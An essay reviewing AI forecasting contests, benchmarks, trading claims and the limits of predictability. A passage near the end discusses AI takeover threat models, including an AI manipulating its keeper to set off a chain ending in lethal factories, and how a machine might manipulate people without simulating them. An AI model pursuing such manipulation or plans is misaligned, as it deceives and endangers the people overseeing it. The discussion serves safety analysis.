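Metaculus's FutureEval contests avoid several of these problems. Each season, ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus chose for their forecasting records, answer some of the same questions as the bots. They have three days for each question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't decide which bots make the team. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of each team's probabilities.

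The head-to-head score for an event that happens is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The right-hand column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 70% |
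|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the last of these results on December 1. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so the contest provides almost no evidence that either team was better. Good Judgment wrote in July, before the spring result came out, that Metaculus's Pros had led every contest by a large margin.

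The best individual forecasters were still human. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. One likely reason the teams could still tie is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts, so their answers had already moved closer together and the median had less error to cancel. Adding bots to a team without regard to quality doesn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

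One season has too few questions to show which team is better when their scores are close. In spring, the teams forecast 99 of the same questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation between questions, clearly distinguishing a 1.25-point gap from zero would take about 800 questions, or eight such seasons.

Luck plays a larger part in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. In spring 2026, a bot from Preseen came third behind two people. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. When the round ended on September 5, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth places, the Hindustan Times reported. By early December, Metaculus had not published results from a later Cup.

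Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Perhaps Liang found a better method, but rankings in the Cup also change a lot. The Preseen bot that came third in spring was fortieth partway through the summer, and only two of spring's ten best human entrants were in the top ten again by then. The Cup's human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future compared these results to exhibition matches.

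The Cup result came well before Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters (the Pros). In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that general models with the standard prompt would pass the site's community of forecasters by April and the Pros by mid-2027. Those models were slightly behind schedule, since in May they were still approaching the community's level. But if a good scaffold puts specialised systems nine months ahead of general models, the same trend would bring them level with the Pros around September 2026, which is roughly consistent with the results of the summer FutureEval contest.

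Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The spring FutureEval questions resolved between January and May, and the Cup covers about four months. Forecasts for a full year have been tested much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announcement invites AI agents to enter a contest on questions that resolve by the end of 2027, which should provide more evidence on these longer forecasts.

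### What backtests add

Backtests can use far more questions than a live contest, but leaked answers are a constant risk. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a system forecasting Google's share price as of mid-2024 searches for an analysis of the stock and finds an article from months later that gives the outcome.

The headline result from Alur and colleagues' system comes from a backtest, so its searches could return information from after the forecasting date. On the 498 questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such information. When they replaced a simpler version's forecasts with 50% on every question with many suspicious results, its score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. That is reassuring, but the model they used to flag leaks caught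 only 16 of the 25 found in a manual check. *AI forecasting in 2026* judged this the most careful of such backtests but did not accept them as proof of parity. The later live contests make the claim of parity more believable than it was when Alur and colleagues published it.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, dealt with leaks by saving web pages in advance. Their test, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. Models can search only the pages saved for each question, about 10,000 of them, and their training data stopped before October.

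Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models in the test, 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143), GPT-5.4 (0.151) and Grok 4.20 (0.165). Part of Claude's lead came from doing better research. When Liptay and colleagues gave the models ready-made summaries instead of letting them search, Claude's score worsened to 0.153, behind Gemini's 0.141.

Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch then built a stronger system, which averages several runs, uses forecasts for related questions and corrects for known biases. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119 to Claude's 0.130, and it cost $1.68 per question instead of $0.55. A forecaster who is 10 percentage points away from the true probability on every question scores 0.01 worse than one who gives the true probability. Because they developed the system on the same questions, some of the gain may not carry over to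 new ones. A simple average of four forecasts, two from Claude and one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4, needs no such tuning and scored 0.125, achieving nearly half of the improvement.

No people made forecasts in this test, so it can't show whether machines match superforecasters. It is mainly useful for studying mistakes. Human experts reviewed 130 questions on which Claude had done especially badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the stronger system. They found serious reasoning errors in 24 of the forecasts but judged most of the 130 to be of high quality.

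The Nigerian lecturers' strike was one of the 24. Claude gave it a 72% chance, largely because the union's president had threatened that the next stage would be total. The president had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet again before deciding. Claude had read this but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger system gave 30%. Its reasoning included the progress in the talks and the union's usual practice of allowing the government some weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended its strike, later signed an agreement, and did not strike again before the end of the year.

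Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling bill. The stronger system gave the bill a 70% chance. Claude gave it 30%, because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on it and never held them. Claude ran 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, but none mentioned the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The government wanted an achievement to present at the summit, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

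In both cases Claude had plenty of facts but misjudged what people wanted, which is a serious weakness in a planner. The stronger system avoided both mistakes, even though it also used existing language models. At least some such errors therefore come from how a system uses its models, and better scaffolds can remove them.

### Winnings on prediction markets

Some claims about AI forecasters concern trading profits. According to the Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market, the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio from June to September.

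A trader can make money without being more accurate than the market overall. In the test by Alur and colleagues, the best blend of the market's and the system's forecasts gave the system one-third of the weight. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance and the system gives it 30%. The blend is about 50%, so a contract that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth only about 50 cents. A trader who bets against the event will profit on average, before fees, even if the market's forecast was closer to the truth than the system's. Traders can also skip questions on which they have no advantage, which contestants seeking a high score usually can't do.

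Speed and volume matter a great deal when each gain is small. Turning $35 into $1.94 million at 1% a time takes about 1,100 successive gains, or five a day for seven months. A person who needs several hours to research each bet couldn't keep that up, but a bot can cover hundreds of markets a week. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one of the main reasons bots make so much money despite forecasting no better than the best people. This reliance on speed and volume also limits the profits. The Preseen developer did not expect to repeat the result, having already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi, and now faces competition from similar bots.

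Luck could also produce such a record. Sixteen wins in a row at even odds, staking everything each time, would turn $35 into about $2.3 million. The chance of that is one in 65,536, but a popular market has many traders, and newspapers don't report the ones who lose their $35. A list of the developer's individual bets would help distinguish skill from luck, since a thousand small gains are much harder to get by luck than a few enormous ones. We can't infer much about skill from FutureSearch's 6% gain over three months, because the gain is too small and the period too short.

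## How much of the future can be predicted at all

People and AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about equally well. The AI systems may be on their way to becoming much better than people, or the best people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case the AI systems will level off near them. The blogger Scott Alexander described these two possibilities in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) and gave about a 70% chance that machines will go far beyond people.

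### Irreducible error and ordinary ignorance

People easily mistake ordinary ignorance for irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove. Suppose a court will announce on Friday whether two companies may merge, and courts allow the merger in 60% of cases that look like this one on paper. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One who says 80% has an expected score of 0.28, because the overconfidence adds 0.2² = 0.04. Better judgement can remove the 0.04 but not the other 0.24.

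More information can improve a forecaster's expected score. Suppose that someone who had read all the judges' earlier rulings could sort merger cases into two equal groups, one in which courts allow the merger 90% of the time and one in which they allow it 30% of the time. That reader's expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.15. The clerk who typed the ruling would already know the outcome and would score 0.

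The size of the irreducible error therefore depends on which information counts as available. Most people would say the clerk's knowledge is unavailable, since the clerk isn't allowed to talk. But the earlier rulings are public, and reading them would reduce the error by 0.09. That 0.09 looks irreducible if no human forecaster has time to read the rulings, but a machine that read them could remove it.

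Nobody can observe the irreducible error in predicting a one-off event, such as a court ruling, because it happens only once. A long record of forecasting scores gives at most an upper bound. If someone averages an error score of 0.15 on a large set of questions, the irreducible error on those questions is probably no higher than that. If nobody has improved on 0.15 for years, forecasters may have reached the limit, or they may all be overlooking the same information. A forecaster who did reliably better would show that 0.15 was not the limit, but more years without improvement would only make it more plausible that it is.

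Better forecasters would have disproved some supposed limits on prediction. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Anyone who had studied only the regular forecasters might have concluded that events become hard to predict beyond two months.

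### Chaos and pinball

For some physical systems, the limit on prediction can be derived from the laws of motion instead of inferred from scores. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, until the original measurements are almost useless. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson respond in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that even if exact knowledge would give exact predictions, predictions of a chaotic system from approximate knowledge don't stay even roughly right for long.

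Heninger's worked example, for the research group AI Impacts, is a simplified pinball table with no slope or friction. The table has only three disks, at the corners of a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance *d*. The ball then hits the curved edge of the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles it, because the ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the ball is therefore off course by at least

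*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball meant for the centre of the next disk may miss it. A bounce or two later, the ball could be almost anywhere. The player can't avoid this by launching the ball more precisely, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

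Because errors grow exponentially, even large gains in precision extend predictions by only a few bounces. If a launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error in the ball's path stays smaller than a disk's radius for three bounces. Making the launcher a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces, because nine bounces multiply an error by almost two million. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and machine tools might be able to predict the ball's path after eight bounces when people could not.

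How much chaos matters elsewhere depends on how fast errors grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a typical timescale of less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. For the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle, which may also be chaotic, the timescale is probably at least 100,000 years. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't prevent us from predicting next year's earthquakes, which are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring anything inside a fault. Markets and politics may well be chaotic because they involve so many people reacting to one another, but this is hard to prove. Unless we know how fast errors grow in them, we can't use the pinball arithmetic to calculate when forecasts would fail.

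Some features of a system can remain predictable even when its details soon become unpredictable. If a minister's neurons behave chaotically, even the best possible copy of the minister's brain would soon stop matching the original, yet colleagues can often predict how the minister will vote. Averages may also remain predictable. After watching ten thousand pinball launches, a person could predict what share of later balls will leave the table on the left, though not where any single ball will leave. Heninger and Johnson add that in messier systems the averages can also drift unpredictably, so this kind of forecast fails too.

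### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to forecast. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit at around two weeks. Forecasts within that limit have improved steadily, and Heninger and Johnson note that the improvement looks linear. They guess that exponentially more computing has gone into an exponentially harder problem, as the pinball example would suggest.

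Astral Codex Ten draws a more hopeful lesson from the same record. Forecasters can predict the weather six days ahead much better than they could in 1990, and they can tell months ahead whether a strong El Niño is coming, though nobody can predict the weather six months ahead. On this view, prediction has some limit, but nobody knows whether it is just above today's best forecasts of world events or far beyond them.

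AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of air flow. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim ran one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, on weather from 2020. They adjusted each forecast's starting conditions until the forecast matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

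Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so this was not a 30-day forecast. Their result suggests that much better measurements of the atmosphere might allow useful forecasts well beyond two weeks, but only if GraphCast behaves like the real atmosphere, which is doubtful. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found, in 2023, that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that physics-based simulations show, a fault that makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. These tests don't overturn the two-week limit, though it may still turn out to be wrong.

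### Are people already near the limit?

The best-known claim that world events can be predicted only to a limited extent is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think human limitations allow machines to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess. At many others, they argue, irreducible error is high and people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

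The contests of 2026 haven't refuted this prediction. It is compatible with both a tie between machines and superforecasters and an AI's win over individual entrants in one Metaculus Cup. Only a lasting machine lead on political questions over a trained team using ordinary software would refute it. Even then, people could argue about how big a meaningful lead has to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since focused more on what happens after a capability exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and slow-moving people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. None of the essay's four main theses concerns forecasting, but it describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Forecasting has features of both. Anyone can check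 whether a government fell, so developers can train a system on thousands of such questions, but deciding which facts bear on the government's survival is open-ended. If irreducible error is the main obstacle, progress on either kind of task will help forecasting very little.

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, also expects a low ceiling on prediction, partly because of a 2010 study in which he, Sharad Goel and colleagues compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film takings. They had grown annoyed at the hype about markets, he recalls in his post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. The markets predicted only slightly better, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) about 3% lower than the simple models' for sports and 6% lower for films.

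Reeves thinks that most forecasting is about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A crude rule, such as giving the better team a 60% chance of winning, captures most of what anyone can know, and studying the star players' social media posts adds only a little. He therefore expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and far better at most other things. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat forecasting as typical of human work. Reeves compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, where a machine's failure to beat people would be little evidence about its abilities. He limits his prediction to the next couple of years and allows in a footnote that an actual superintelligence might be different.

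Alexander first responds to the 3% figure. In the sports data, a model that used the teams' win-loss records beat a model that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market beat the better model by another 0.4 points, half as much as the gain from knowing who was playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because predictable results would put viewers off. The simple model for films already used the number of screens each film would open on and the number of people searching for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

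For these reasons, sport is a poor guide to politics, but they don't show how much better political forecasts could get. Alexander points out that the sports markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. The larger gap may come mostly from easy questions. If only one question in ten resolves as "yes", a person who always says 10% scores 0.09, which is 0.16 better than answering 50%, without knowing anything about the individual questions.

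### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families study, a long-running survey of American families, provided a much larger test. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for the children and their households when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best entries explained roughly a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

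This is better evidence of a limit on prediction than the sports study, because many teams using different methods got nearly the same results. However, they all used the same survey, which could easily have missed an inspiring teacher at twelve or a parent's new job that better records might have caught. The survey also had three times as many variables as families, and with data like that even a very good method may fail to find patterns that are there.

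In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues used a far larger dataset, Danish registers covering millions of people. They trained a model with the same basic design as a language model, treating each life as a text and each job, diagnosis or change of income as a word. The model predicted which adults would die within four years considerably better than standard methods. This suggests that poor predictions from data on a few thousand families are weak evidence about what richer data would allow, though it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because early death is a very different outcome from school grades.

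AI forecasters' mistakes on world events also give mixed evidence. Experts found no serious reasoning error in most of the bad forecasts they reviewed for Liptay and colleagues, so those failures presumably came from missing information or bad luck, and better reasoning alone wouldn't have prevented them. But *Telling the Future* argues that AI forecasters are still well short of the best they could do, because some of their faults should be fairly easy to fix.

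### Alexander's estimates of the ceiling

Alexander tries to quantify how much forecasting could improve, using a scale based on Metaculus's comparisons of people and AI, with GPT-4's forecasting ability set at zero. He describes all the values as approximate and some as guesses from rough arithmetic.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
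| Best general AI model, without a special scaffold | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| World's best forecasting team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Alexander then estimates how well machines would forecast if their advantage over people matched some earlier advance. If it equalled the markets' advantage over simple models in the 2010 study, he calculates, machines would reach at most 56. If machines beat Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety beat the best forecasters of 2010, they would reach 65. He also considers chess, where machines passed the human champion in 1997 and kept improving, but that comparison requires knowing how close the best people came to perfect play.

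These figures depend heavily on the guesses behind them. The 65 matches a rise from 35 to 50, the top of the best team's range, followed by another 15 points. If the best team is instead at 40, the bottom of its range, the same reasoning gives 45. Alexander also notes that Samotsvety's estimate of its own lead is generous. The 56 depends on how scores are converted. By Alexander's figures, the professionals' Brier score is about 0.12, and a 6% cut in typical error would lower it to about 0.106. If points on his scale correspond roughly evenly to gains in Brier score, that cut is worth six to eight points, which puts the ceiling at 41 to 43.

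The larger difficulty is that each estimate depends on there being room for another advance like an earlier one, which Reeves, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The estimates show what moderate progress would look like if that room exists.

The trend in AI scores should be more informative. In a July post, Alexander put it at 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the best specialised systems would rise from 30 in August 2026 to about 41 a year later, clearly above the professionals, and would pass 56 around the start of 2029. If they stall in the high thirties while general models keep improving at other work, the likely explanation will be a low ceiling on how much can be predicted. Alexander expects a decisive answer by mid-2028.

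An average score could still hide large differences between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who completely understood AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, since the answer also depends on laws that nobody has yet proposed and perhaps on wars. But he is right that better understanding would help far more with this question than with predicting the result of a football match between equal teams.

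### Planning around what nobody can predict

If the ceiling on prediction turns out to be low, that would protect people from at least some of the ways a machine might outplan them. AI Impacts shows that chaos rules out some frightening plans. In one kind of story, an AI says something to its keeper that slightly alters the keeper's tone with the next person, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could rely on such a plan, because the outcome would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

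A sensible planner would choose a plan that avoids what can't be predicted. Professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table instead of calculating twelve bounces ahead. They catch it on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argued that a machine's owner could likewise ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

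Planners can also correct errors before they grow. If the player of the idealised game could nudge the ball after every bounce, aiming to within a tenth of a millimetre, the ball would be only about half a millimetre off when it reached the next disk, and the game could go on indefinitely. Another commenter noted that sensitivity to small disturbances makes a chaotic system easier to steer, because a weak push can have a large effect. But the planner has to keep measuring and pushing. AI Impacts observes that anyone controlling the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their actions daily. Opponents can also counter the planner's actions, and they can make themselves harder to predict by acting at random, as guards do when they vary their patrol times.

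Unpredictable events give the weaker side in a contest only limited protection, because both sides face them. Nobody can predict the dice in backgammon, yet good players beat bad ones. A player who wins 55% of single games will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time and a match of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. Luck therefore gives people a real chance against a slightly better planner when one event decides the outcome, as in a coup attempt, but much less of a chance in a commercial rivalry made up of thousands of decisions. AI Impacts similarly argues, against Barak and Edelman, that extra intelligence helps less where the world is chaotic but still helps, and that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

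Manipulation also doesn't require predicting exactly how a particular person will respond. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, a machine can't simulate someone, test ten thousand sentences on the simulation and pick the one that works. But con artists manage without this by writing to many people and concentrating on the few who reply.

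## Forecasting over years and decades

AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate on events a few months away. Neither has a comparable record for ten-year forecasts, which many important plans require. According to the Hindustan Times, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. But good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

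### Why skill at short forecasts may not carry over

A person who forecasts a month ahead can learn from more than a hundred results in ten years, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets about four tries in a career.

Short questions may also teach forecasters the wrong habits for long ones. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short forecasts but perhaps a bad one for long forecasts. A government at risk of falling within a week usually survives, so a forecaster who learns to expect survival will do well on short questions. The same habit would mislead the forecaster over twenty years, because few governments last that long.

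Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year. In each quiet year, a forecaster who says 2% has a Brier score of 0.0004, while one who says 0% has a perfect score of 0. The forecaster who ignores pandemics has about a two-thirds chance (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) of staying ahead for twenty years. In the year a pandemic starts, the first forecaster scores 0.9604 and the second scores 1. That difference of about 0.04 is larger than the 0.02 the first forecaster would lose over fifty quiet years. A contest that picks the best forecasters after five years would usually favour the wrong one.

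### How well people have done

The 2015 finding by Mellers and colleagues about superforecasters at 300 days suggests that skill can slow the loss of accuracy as the forecast horizon lengthens, but 300 days is less than a year. Philip Tetlock was pessimistic about much longer horizons, and wrote in the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, in a passage Sempere quotes, that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the odd lucky hit. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, checked the figures from that research and found a smaller decline than it had assumed from hearing the claim. "Long-term" in those results usually meant three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

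The 25-year forecasts have since come due. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues call the nuclear result a surprise, because the experts could distinguish the countries that would get the bomb from those that wouldn't as far as 25 years ahead.

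One plausible reason for the difference is that a weapons programme requires reactors, engineers and many years, so a specialist can see who has started. Borders can change suddenly, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up. A forecast's difficulty depends only partly on the length of time. A commentary on the study, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, notes that it is easy to predict someone's routine tomorrow and also plausible to predict that the continents will one day rejoin. Forecasting over the years and decades in between is difficult.

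According to Sempere, the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07. This looks better than the scores in the short-range contests because the events were rare. Forecasting a base rate of 7.6% every time would also score 0.07. The experts' ability to tell the countries apart is better evidence of foresight than the score.

Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn much from most other long-range forecasts, even after looking for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioning a new study of them. Many of the forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would count. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it covered only those aged 15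 and over, and the two sources disagreed.

The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, but not for someone who claimed to be 90% sure. Most of the studies also didn't record what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time. A forecast that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years is correct but not impressive. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since hardly any of these projects planned to check the forecasts later.

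Developers who want a machine to practise long-range forecasting can't simply train it on old forecasts and their results. They have to create practice questions themselves or find a way to test the machine without waiting decades.

### Models that have read only old texts

Asking a current AI model to pretend that it is 1990 doesn't work, because its training data covers the decades since. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found signs of such hindsight when models "predicted" election winners from candidates' biographies and companies' future risks from earnings calls.

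Restricting the model's searches to old documents doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "January 6th" that allows only documents from 2020 or earlier. The results have an oddly strong connection with American politics, because the search engine learned from text written after the attack on the US Capitol on that date in 2021.

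A cleaner method is to train a new model on only old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on writing from before 1918, lists several other attempts. These include ChronoGPT, a series of models with a cutoff in each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a model has read nothing written after 1999, researchers can ask it for a 25-year forecast and score the answer today.

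The largest of these models in the published comparisons is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on English text from before 1931, then measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text, so a description is surprising if the model gave its actual words low probabilities. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

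*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. The test used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's surprise also rose for events after its cutoff, while the surprise of a modern model, which had read about the later events, stayed comparatively flat.

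The rise in surprise may reflect changes in language and subject matter more than any failure to foresee events, so there is good reason not to treat it as a measure of how quickly foresight fades. A reader in 1930 might have thought a flight to the Moon quite likely by 1970 and still been baffled by the wording of a news report about Apollo 11. The evidence comes from *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tested models of classical Chinese on yearly chronicles of events before and after 1840. Among models trained on older texts, surprise rose for later years whether or not the training text stopped in 1840. One model had trained on a collection that contained the test chronicles, and its surprise rose as much as that of a model trained only on older text.

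None of these tests asked the models for probabilities that could be scored against outcomes. A better test would pair each real event with a similar one that didn't happen, so that both descriptions were about equally unfamiliar, and ask which was more likely.

People have informally asked Talkie for predictions, with mixed results. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes another user's test, in which Talkie predicted that a world war would occur in 1936, that people would use flying machines for everyday transport, and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. Quoting only one of these answers could make Talkie look either very good or very bad at prediction.

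Even a good prediction might come from later information that leaked into a model's training text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because its training text included modern introductions and misdated documents.

These models are also weak by current standards. On a multiple-choice test of difficult school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%, Luo and colleagues report 27.9% for TypewriterLM, 35.6% for Talkie and 51.6% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters. This is partly because the software that reads the scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they can collect enough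 old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a much better test subject, but it would still be far behind the AI systems that now match superforecasters, so a poor result would be only weak evidence about machines in general.

### Forecasting a simulated world

A computer game can cover a long history in a short time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which nations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Lee and colleagues ran 11 games and gave AI models a report on each one as it stood at turn 60. One report has about 300 lines of tables and events, plus six maps. The models forecast what would happen between 30 and 210 turns later. For example, they forecast whether the Komi, who held about 19 cities at turn 60, would have more than 25 at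 turn 240. Nothing about these games was on the web, and the researchers could score the forecasts immediately.

They report detailed results for nine models, all released in 2025. On 4,655 yes-or-no questions, the best, GPT-5.1, had a Brier score of 0.220, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.313. The models' average score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, then improved to 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average at either 150 or 210 turns. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the reports wasn't the main cause of the poor scores.

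The models were especially bad at allowing for disasters. They had to name an amount of gold that a nation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that amount about half the time. A planner that made this mistake would keep far too little in reserve.

Lee and colleagues also compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions about the real world. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210 turns. This pattern is too erratic to establish that long-range forecasting is a partly separate skill, although the drop between 30 and 150 turns would fit that idea.

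There is no useful human comparison yet. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast was no better than treating every range of possible answers as equally likely. The game is also easier to plan in than the real world, because the rival nations follow fixed rules and don't adapt as human opponents would.

Lee and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, replaying the game many times from the same turn with different random numbers and counting how often each event happens. This may be the most valuable use of the game, because it would give a close estimate of the true probability, and so of the irreducible error, which nobody can observe for a one-off event in the real world.

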